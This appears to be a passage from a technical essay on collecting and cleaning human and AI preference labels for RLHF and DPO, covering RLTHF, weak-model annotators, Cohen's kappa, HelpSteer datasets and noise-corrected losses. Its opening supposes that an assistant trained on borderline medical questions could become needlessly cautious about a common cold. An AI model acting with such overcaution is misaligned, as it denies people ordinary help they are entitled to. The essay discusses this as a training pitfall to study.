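Training on hard cases, even varied ones, can make a model misjudge ordinary ones. Clickbait made up less than 1% of real ads but about 40% of the expert-labelled set, so a model trained on that set could flag too many ordinary ads as clickbait. An assistant trained mostly on borderline medical questions, with annotators who usually prefer the cautious answer, could become needlessly cautious when asked about a common cold.

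The method can also miss errors that the model makes with confidence. If a new kind of scam appears and the first model labels every such ad benign, those ads have no neighbours with the opposite label and may never reach an expert. Spending part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen examples would help with both problems, though a random sample will contain few rare cases.

### RLTHF: sending people the likely mistakes

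*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses people mainly to correct a language model's labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use it to rank the same pairs by how strongly it supports GPT-4o's choice.

Suppose GPT-4o has mistakenly preferred the hot wash for the wool sweater. The reward model has also learned from thousands of GPT-4o's other labels, most of which favour careful advice, so it may well score the cold-water answer higher. The pair then falls near the bottom of the ranking, among the likely mistakes. At the very bottom, where the reward model's scores contradict GPT-4o's labels most strongly, the method reverses the labels without human review. People judge pairs from just above that point.

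In the next round, the reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels it most strongly supports. The researchers ran several rounds on a quarter of the data. They then used the final reward model to label the entire dataset and trained a policy on it with DPO. People labelled about 9,700 examples (6%) from HH-RLHF and about 6,500 (7%) from TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

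The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each policy beat the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of the preference labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| All human labels, after automatic correction | 55.7 | 60.2 |

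RLTHF did better than full human annotation on both datasets. Targeting the human labels seems to have been important, because the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples helped much less. Repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful AI labels also mattered. When the researchers dropped both steps, the reward model's accuracy hardly improved over five rounds.

However, this experiment reused existing human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all of them, then reversed the labels that contradicted its predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). RLTHF's human labels came from this corrected set. The "6% of human labels" therefore contained information from all the labels, and the correction had already removed many of the judgements that another reward model would find hard to learn.

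RLTHF's final reward model matched 89.6% of the corrected labels on HH-RLHF. But *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only 63% for the dataset's helpfulness comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard, even a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single person's label only about 75% of the time. Real annotators would give RLTHF much noisier corrections, especially because it sends them the hardest pairs. The method may still work, but the claim that 6% is enough needs testing with new human labels.

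RLTHF can also miss confident mistakes. If GPT-4o makes the same error throughout the dataset, the reward model will learn to reward it. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) try to catch such errors in reasoning problems. They have a model answer each question several times and measure its confidence by the share of answers that agree. The checker receives the questions with the least agreement, plus some with high agreement that look unlike any the model is known to have solved correctly.

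On a school maths test, this raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6% over four rounds, while checking random questions raised it to 34.6%. Maths problems have definite answers, though. When someone asks for advice, agreement between repeated answers is a less obvious sign of quality.

Developers could also try to predict how best to divide labelling between people and AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes hybrid preference routing, which estimates how well reward models would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels and then picks a mixture. Its experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, so they don't show whether DPO would benefit.

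### Small models as annotators

The model that labels the rest doesn't have to be large. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in several datasets. They used these small models to label the other 70% of the pairs, then trained much larger models on the results.

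The small annotators were often wrong. On HH-RLHF, they matched the human label only 63% to 64% of the time. To limit the damage, the researchers multiplied each pair's loss by a confidence weight,

weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the probability the annotator gave to the answer it chose. A pair with p at 0.73 gets a weight of 0.46, while one at 0.55 gets only 0.10.

On average, models trained this way did better than models trained with DPO on all the human labels. On HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its SFT version 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for full human labelling, but a smaller OPT model did slightly worse with this method than with full labelling (69.9% against 71.9%). Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and used a reward model as the judge. Their result is promising, but it may partly reflect the small annotators and the judge scoring responses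 similarly.

The approach also takes a lot of human work. Thirty per cent of HH-RLHF is about 51,000 labels, which would take about 800 hours at 57 seconds each.

The confidence weights also make hard cases count for less, which is the opposite of what a person might expect from active learning. This fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that difficult pairs can harm training. A model may therefore not learn the most from the pairs on which people could best correct it.

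### Spending a fixed number of human hours

A team with a fixed number of hours has to weigh a small number of human labels against a larger number of less reliable ones. Xu, Parmar and colleagues prove a result that gives a rough exchange rate. Suppose N human labels are all correct, and a model adds M labels that are wrong at random with probability ε. Adding them reduces the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy by a factor of at least

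√(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

In effect, a machine label with probability ε of being wrong counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a correct human label. That fraction is 0.64 when the chance of error is 10%, 0.25 when it is 25%, and zero when it is 50%.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) made almost exactly the comparison a small team needs. They trained some models with DPO on just 500 existing human labels from HH-RLHF. For others, they used the same labels to train a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, and then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs for DPO. With another language model as the judge, the probe-labelled data worked better for four of the five models.

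They then gave more human labels to the models trained directly on them. These models still lost in four of five cases with 1,000 labels, but won in all five with 2,500. The probe matched 57% to 62% of the human labels, so by the exchange rate above, its 50,000 labels should be worth about 1,000 to 2,900 human ones. That estimate fits the results surprisingly well for such a simple formula, although some human labels were wrong and the probe's errors were probably not random.

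At five minutes a pair, 1,000 labels take one person about three weeks and 2,500 take about seven. This suggests mixed labelling for a team that can collect only a few hundred labels and small-set labelling for one that can collect several thousand. But Afzali and colleagues found that their method beat direct training at every dataset size they tried, even with tens of thousands of human labels, where the formula predicts the opposite. Their confidence weights or their choice of judge may explain the difference. Galatolo and Beloucif also found that other training methods tolerated the probe's errors better than DPO did, so with those methods the crossover could occur at a larger number of labels.

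Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and synthetic pairs at equal dollar cost. They assumed $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and one or two cents for a synthetic one, including the text. With budgets up to $1,000, enough for 769 human-labelled pairs, synthetic data always did at least as well as human labels. Human labels did better only with 10,000 pairs, and then only on helpfulness and for two of three models. In summarisation, training a Qwen model on 230 human-labelled pairs cut its win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

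With $13,000 to spend, no mixture of the two sources had a higher average win rate than the better source alone. But Banerjee and colleagues didn't direct people to the likely mistakes, so their mixtures are closer to the random baseline in the RLTHF experiment than to RLTHF. They leave targeted human labels to future work.

A team that wants every example checked but has time for only a few hundred should probably write or edit demonstrations rather than label preference pairs, because the evidence that a few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour comes mostly from demonstrations. If the team has time for several thousand labels, a varied set of pairs that includes some random ones is a reasonable choice. Mixed labelling has to be clearly better to justify giving up full checking.

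Mixed labelling leaves the policy with less direct human feedback than the percentages suggest. In RLTHF, people judged 6% or 7% of the pairs, but the final reward model relabelled the whole dataset, including those pairs. Afzali and colleagues' larger models trained only on pairs that the small annotator models had labelled. In both cases, the human labels were used to train a model to label pairs, and the policy never trained directly on a person's judgement.

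The human corrections also don't show how accurate the remaining labels are, because people saw mostly the suspicious ones. To test for serious misunderstandings, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from the region where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's labels. A random sample of the final labels would be more informative. If people judged 300 of them and found 10% wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 7% and 13%. At five minutes each, that would take 25 hours, which a team should subtract from its labelling time before comparing the two approaches.

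Small-set labelling leaves no label unchecked, but nobody looks at the large pool of remaining examples. A person can vouch for all 500 pairs without knowing whether they include anything like the questions users will ask. Reading a random sample of the rejected prompts is a quick way to find out, because a reader can spot a missing subject in seconds without judging any answers.

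## Measuring agreement and correcting wrong labels

Even careful people mislabel some preference pairs, and the labels alone don't show which ones are wrong. To find out how common the mistakes are, a team has to ask people to judge some pairs again. This takes time that could go into judging new pairs, which are usually more useful for training data. The main exceptions are small, fixed datasets and test sets.

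### From written guidelines to a final label

A labelling project normally starts with written guidelines that define "better" and explain what to do when aims conflict. For the wool sweater question, the guidelines might require labellers to rank advice that would ruin the sweater below advice that wouldn't, even if the harmful advice is friendlier.

Candidates then take a qualifying test. For the original HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA gave people a training course and trial assignments, and only those who passed could join, according to Wang and colleagues. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators also needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. They were not allowed to use language models. That rule is important for any human-labelled dataset, because an annotator who pastes both answers into a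 chatbot is supplying AI feedback.

Everyone then labels the same few dozen pairs in a trial round, and the team revises the guidelines wherever people disagreed. Some of these disagreements are about what the labeling question means rather than how good the answers are. While collecting HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its contractor Scale AI had to clarify whether "coherence" covered earlier turns of the conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the user's request was unclear.

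In the main round, two or more people label at least some of the pairs without seeing each other's choices. A reviewer can then check the labels, preferably after choosing independently, since people easily approve a reasonable-looking label without much thought.

When people still disagree, an experienced annotator can adjudicate by reading the pair and everyone's reasons before deciding. Large projects often take a majority vote or drop the pair instead. Adjudication is slower, but it keeps difficult pairs in the dataset and shows the team where its guidelines are unclear.

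### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label pairs by flipping coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator picks the first answer about half the time, chance agreement is 50%. Two annotators who agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate among InstructGPT's contractors, then have a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect.

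Chance agreement is much higher when one label is rare. If two people each mark 5% of ads as clickbait, they would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only .47.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The usual version squares the differences:

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two ratings) ÷ (mean squared difference expected by chance)

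Weighted kappa squares the gap between two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. It can therefore be high even if people rarely give the same score. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 run from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.27, so the squared difference expected by chance is about 3.2. Two annotators who were always one point apart would have a weighted kappa of 1 − 1/3.2, or .69. A weighted kappa of .69 for ratings therefore doesn't show better labelling than an ordinary kappa of .46 for choices between two answers.

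### How HelpSteer2 raised its kappa

*HelpSteer2* discloses more than most papers about how its agreement figures changed. About 1,000 annotators rated answers, two per prompt, for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

| Stage | Weighted kappa, helpfulness | Weighted kappa, coherence | What changed |
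|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | .465 | .169 | – |
| After improvements | .706 | .387 | Clearer guidelines; only the three most similar ratings kept; at least two human reviews of each annotation; unreliable annotators removed |
| After final filter | .791 | .428 | Prompts removed if helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than two points |

The final filter removed about 10% of the examples. Overall, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations, so a team that copies this procedure can expect to pay for about two annotations for each one it keeps. Most of the exclusions seem to have come from Scale AI's quality control, because keeping three ratings out of an average of 3.41 and then dropping a tenth of the examples would exclude only about a fifth of the annotations.

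The clearer guidelines probably did make annotators more consistent, but the other changes would have raised kappa even if nobody had become more accurate. Suppose five people label each pair by flipping a coin. At least three of the five coins always match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the labels are random. Removing annotators who often disagree with their colleagues also raises kappa, and can remove a careful person from a careless group.

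Filtering can still produce a better dataset. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will be unanimous on 59% of pairs, and the unanimous labels will be right 99% of the time. But the team will lose 41% of its pairs, including, in practice, most of the hard ones. To measure how well people agree, a team should calculate kappa before discarding anything, or ask new annotators to label a random sample of the finished dataset.

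The finished HelpSteer2 dataset had 10,681 prompts with two answers each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model reached 92.0%, the top score in June 2024. The Llama model scored 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which is about 16 times as large as HelpSteer2. Better labels probably explain only part of the difference between the Llama model's two scores, since HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger models and its ratings contain more information than a choice between two answers.

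### High agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA used a similar procedure in 2025 for the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. For each pair, three to five annotators said that one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid. NVIDIA removed any pair that received even one "neither" vote. For each remaining pair, it kept the three most similar labels and removed the pair if those differed by more than two points.

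The weighted kappa was .890, but this figure describes the labels that survived the filtering and not how often the annotators originally agreed.

The best reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder successors to RewardBench. These scores were roughly ten points above the best earlier results. About half of the improvement came from the data, since the same starting model reached 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on the previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference.

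Kappa was a poor predictor of which subsets were most useful. The 82.4% score came from training only on the 8,063 multilingual pairs, which had the lowest kappa of the four subsets (.857). Training on all four gave 78.5%. Answer length misled the model trained on the English subsets more than the multilingual model. The English model ranked a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The multilingual model's rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. If annotators share a preference for long answers, they will agree with one another, and kappa will be high.

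But training with the English reward model produced the better policy. It raised a Llama assistant's score on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user questions, from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. A team therefore can't rely on kappa or a reward-model benchmark to predict which labels will produce the better assistant.

### One label or three

The earlier estimate that each of InstructGPT's contractors was right with a probability p of about 84% is the solution of

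p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

since two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%.

To compare costs, we can treat the information in a label as proportional to (2p − 1)², the exchange rate used earlier for machine labels. When annotators choose between two answers, this quantity equals their kappa.

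| Labels per pair | Majority is right | Information per pair | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.9 | 0.38 |

Three labels on one pair provide about 1.6 times as much information as one label, at three times the cost. One label on each of three different pairs would provide three times as much information for the same labeling cost, and would cover more subjects. Labeling new pairs is therefore better value as long as the pairs are cheap to make, which they usually are when a model writes the answers.

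Repeated labels become competitive when the pairs are expensive to prepare, for example because a doctor has to write each prompt. With these numbers, three labels per pair are worth it if preparing a pair costs more than about 2.2 times as much as labelling it.

A team can also save money by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same majority as asking three people, but takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair and lowers the break-even point to about the cost of one label. The pairs most worth adjudicating are those with a 2–1 vote, which is still no more reliable than a single label because the two opposing votes cancel out.

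All of this assumes that disagreements are mistakes. Suppose instead that 45% of the pairs were so clear that everyone agreed, and the other 55% were pure toss-ups. Annotators would again agree 72.6% of the time, but extra votes would add nothing, because the toss-ups would have no right answer.

Three labels per pair can't distinguish these two situations, since both would produce unanimous votes on 59% of pairs. With five labels, the unanimous share would differ, at 41% if every disagreement were a mistake and 49% if the disagreements came from toss-ups. It may therefore be useful to collect five labels on a few hundred pairs before deciding how many to collect on the rest.

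Repeated labels make more sense when the dataset is small and the team can't extend it. If mistakes are independent, about 82 of 500 pairs would be wrong with one label each, and about 36 with a majority vote of three. The model can learn these mistakes because fine-tuning usually goes over a small dataset several times, and there may be no similar pairs to offset them. The team also needs repeated labels if it wants to claim that it has double-checked the dataset.

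Test sets need repeated labels too, because a wrong label there can make a good model look bad. *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, studies how to divide a fixed budget between test examples and raters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that the usual three to five raters per example were too few for reliable benchmarks, and that at least ten were needed. But if only the majority vote matters, many examples with fewer raters each work better. About 1,000 annotations can be enough if the team divides them well between examples and raters.

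### Finding careless annotators

Some annotators stop reading and start guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this in *How Humans Help LLMs* by assuming that an annotator judges a fraction η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. They then ask how many pairs a manager has to check to detect the guessing.

An expert can check for careless annotators by labelling some of the same pairs, but careful annotators often disagree with experts too, which makes the two hard to tell apart. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to relabel roughly 10 to 50 percent of a week's work. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough.

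Their alternative is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice and see whether they make the same choice. The chance of matching is

expert check: 1/2 + c × η/2

repeated pair: 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η/2

Here c measures how strongly careful annotators and experts tend to agree, and δ measures how inconsistent a careful annotator is. Repeated pairs work better when 1 − δ is larger than c.

Suppose a manager wants to distinguish a careful annotator from one who guesses on 20% of pairs, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If careful annotators agree with the expert 72.6% of the time, the guesser will agree 68.1% of the time, and the manager needs about 1,100 expert checks. If careful annotators make the same choice 95% of the time when they see a pair again, the guesser will do so 86% of the time, and the manager needs only about 110 repeats.

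However, careful people may not be that consistent. In the small experiment described earlier, participants who saw the same pairs three days later made the same choice only 68% of the time. If careful annotators were no more consistent than that, the manager would need about 1,900 repeats, and expert checks would be the better method. Repeats also can't reveal that someone always picks the longer answer, because that person makes the same choice each time, but swapping the order of the answers catches people who always click on the left.

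Detecting guessing takes less work with pairs that have an obvious winner. If careful annotators get 98% of these pairs right, someone who guesses on a fifth of them will get about 88%, and roughly 60 pairs will be enough to tell the two apart. Obvious pairs don't test judgement on hard ones, though, and annotators may learn to spot the obvious pairs.

In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to filter labels from chatbot users, whom a company can't ask to label the same thing twice. The company shows each user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the strong model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from many such choices, and the company trains only on labels from attentive users. A manager could do the same with paid annotators.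 However, someone who really prefers the weaker model's style could look careless.

How a company pays annotators can also encourage them to read carefully. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold. If the company makes 100 times as many checks, its loss from not observing quality directly shrinks about 100-fold under steadily rising pay, but only a little more than 10-fold under the single bonus.

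### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

Random labeling mistakes narrow the gap a model learns between the scores of good and bad answers. If 99% of careful annotators prefer the cold-water answer and a random 10% of labels then flip, the gap will be about 2.1 points instead of 4.6.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this in the loss function. If a fraction ε of labels has flipped at random, the corrected loss for a pair labelled in favour of A is

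corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(A, B) − ε × loss(B, A)] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

where loss(A, B) is the ordinary DPO loss and loss(B, A) is the loss with the label reversed. The correction works on average. Suppose A is truly better. With probability 1 − ε the team uses the formula as written, and with probability ε it uses the formula with A and B swapped. When one adds the two cases together, weighted by their probabilities, the loss(B, A) terms cancel and exactly loss(A, B) remains.

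If ε is 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 × loss(A, B) − 0.125 × loss(B, A). If ε is 40%, the multipliers grow to 3 and 2, so the training signal becomes much noisier. At 50%, the labels are random and the formula divides by zero.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This stops the policy from becoming too certain of any label, but the resulting loss is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels, as *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) points out.

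The corrected loss requires the team to know ε in advance, and it is easy to choose the wrong value. Disagreement between annotators is a poor estimate because DPO already accounts for people splitting on close calls, so using InstructGPT's 16% would count those close calls twice. The fraction of pairs on which annotators guess is more relevant. Half of guesses are right by luck, so guessing on 20% of pairs flips 10% of labels. The monitoring methods described above can therefore provide a rough value for ε.

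The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, whereas people make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the method can reverse the label. This is more realistic, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

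For small datasets, I would be wary of the corrected loss even with a good value of ε.

Once the policy gives the labelled answer a 97% chance of being preferred, ordinary DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of only 0.03. With ε at 10%, the corrected loss still gives it a weight of about 0.16 in the same direction. If the label is wrong, only similar pairs with correct labels can counteract this, and a set of 500 pairs may not contain any.

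### What cleaning does to the trained model

The most direct evidence comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compares 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets, then scored its answers with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. People labelled HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, a language model labelled UltraFeedback, and PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of labels. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

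| Treatment | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary DPO | 6.00 | 6.51 | 6.32 | 4.11 |
| Remove pairs where GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 5.66 | 6.93 | 4.19 |
| Reverse the label where GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.75 | 3.99 |
| Remove pairs where most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 6.83 | 8.48 | 4.25 |
| Reverse the label where most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 5.46 | 3.18 | 4.03 |
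| None, noise-corrected DPO | 4.24 | 5.81 | 4.90 | 3.66 |

Removing suspicious pairs worked better than reversing their labels in every comparison in the table. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six reward models had flagged and found that many had poor prompts rather than wrong labels. Some users had just said hello or had asked for product descriptions without supplying any product data, and reversing the label doesn't help when both answers are useless.

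The noise-corrected loss did worse than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Different settings might have improved its performance, but the result is a reason to test the correction before relying on it.

Cleaning with the six reward models also helped much more where the original quality control was weaker. On HH-RLHF, it raised the scores of all five base models Yeh and Li tested by 0.7 to 1.4 points. On HelpSteer2, which people had already filtered heavily, it clearly helped one model, made almost no difference to another and slightly lowered the scores of three.

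A reward model might favour policies trained on data that other reward models had approved, so GPT-4o also compared the answers to 200 prompts. It rated the cleaned-data model at least as good 70.5% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75.0% on HelpSteer2. These figures count ties as successes, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Nobody knew which labels were wrong, so the study can't show how many good pairs each method threw away.

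For a hand-checked dataset, the reward models' flags are probably most useful for choosing which pairs to reread. If the models flag 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, one person can reread them in about 167 hours at five minutes each, and then correct the label, remove the pair or leave it unchanged. This way, a person makes the final decision, and hard pairs aren't discarded just because several models got them wrong.

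Researchers also study label errors by adding them on purpose. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the ratings in three datasets into good-or-bad labels and flipped some of them. They then compared ordinary training with their own method, which ignores labels that conflict with those on similar answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057.

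The effect on the trained assistants was smaller. When the researchers used these reward models for reinforcement learning, the share of a Qwen model's answers that another language model judged safe rose on three tests of harmful requests, from 72.7% to 74.5%, from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4%. A Llama model improved by 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. The experiment doesn't include an assistant trained with the unflipped labels, so the gains measure how much the method recovered but not how much damage the errors did.

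### Are 39% of HH-RLHF labels wrong?

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels were wrong in the original datasets. They used Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, or 39%, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer and 48% in SHP, a set of human preferences from online forums.

The 39% comes from one detection method and is probably too high. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 comparisons, so 321,600 examples is nearly two per comparison. Pan and colleagues seem to have treated each answer as a separate example, labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. But a preference label only ranks one answer against another. If both answers about the wool sweater are excellent, one of them still gets the "bad" label, and a program that checks that answer alone may reasonably flag the label as a mistake.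 HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer separately, which avoids this problem and may explain much of the difference between the datasets.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how often people agree. If 39% of labels were wrong at random, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time. The 63% agreement rate mentioned earlier for HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons would imply an error rate of only about 25%, even if every disagreement were a mistake. Some disagreements are surely differences of taste, so the true error rate may be lower.

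New human judgements would answer the question better than any of these calculations. At 57 seconds per judgement, three annotators could each judge 300 randomly chosen comparisons in about 14 hours of combined work. An adjudicator could then decide which of the original labels were clearly wrong.

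## When annotators want different things

An adjudicator who rereads a disputed pair sometimes finds that no annotator made a mistake. For example, one real prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Careful annotators may still disagree because some prefer thorough answers and others prefer short ones, and asking another reviewer only adds another personal preference.

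Checking can't remove disagreements about values or about what the user meant. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A label shows which date the annotator had in mind, but it doesn't show that the other date is wrong.

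### How common contested pairs are

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such disagreements in two datasets in which several people labeled each pair. MultiPref's annotators chose an answer or a tie and marked each preference as slight or strong. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. In the table, a pair is contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly.

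| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | .268 | .389 |
| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

The HelpSteer2 column includes pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public dataset because annotators disagreed too much.

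The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset by cause, with a kappa of just under .6. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
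| Verbosity | The long and short necklace answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pots, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One answer rejects physical punishment of pets; the other suggests methods | 16% | 0% |
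| Capabilities | One answer declines a garbled sum; the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An unsuitable algorithm in an answer about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error.

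This seems broadly right, but with samples of this size, the percentages could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also assigned the causes themselves, so an annotator's random click on the necklace pair could look like a preference for short answers.

Other experiments suggest that some disagreements depend on how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, once by choosing between the answers and once by scoring each answer alone. Two people judged each pair. They disagreed sharply on 13% of the choices and about 10% of the scores, but the two sets of disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter. This small overlap suggests that differences in taste or values don't explain all of the disagreement.

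Some annotators may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form an answer on the spot, especially on questions about values. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The repeated pairs used to detect careless annotators can partly test for this, since a disagreement is probably real if both sides make the same choices again.

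A forced choice can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. However, participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

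### How reward models treat contested pairs

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent that some people love an answer and others dislike it. It could still score two contested answers about equally, but the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* usually didn't. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores put the winning answer ahead by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they disagreed. The lead was 1.34 points on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

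A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the main version, each answer's score follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The distribution of the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability of each label. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

Suppose the short necklace answer scores 0.2 points higher than the long one on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 2. The model would predict that 26% of people strongly prefer the short answer and 20% strongly prefer the long one. For two nearly identical answers with the same average difference but a standard deviation of 0.5, it would predict a tie about 65% of the time and almost no strong preferences. A standard reward model with the same average scores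 would treat these two pairs identically.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detected contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen uncontested pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

For standard models, the researchers treated a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. This did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49. On MultiPref, the distributional model reached 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a standard model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.489 for the best standard model. The main version of the distributional model predicted which answer people preferred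 as well as standard models did.

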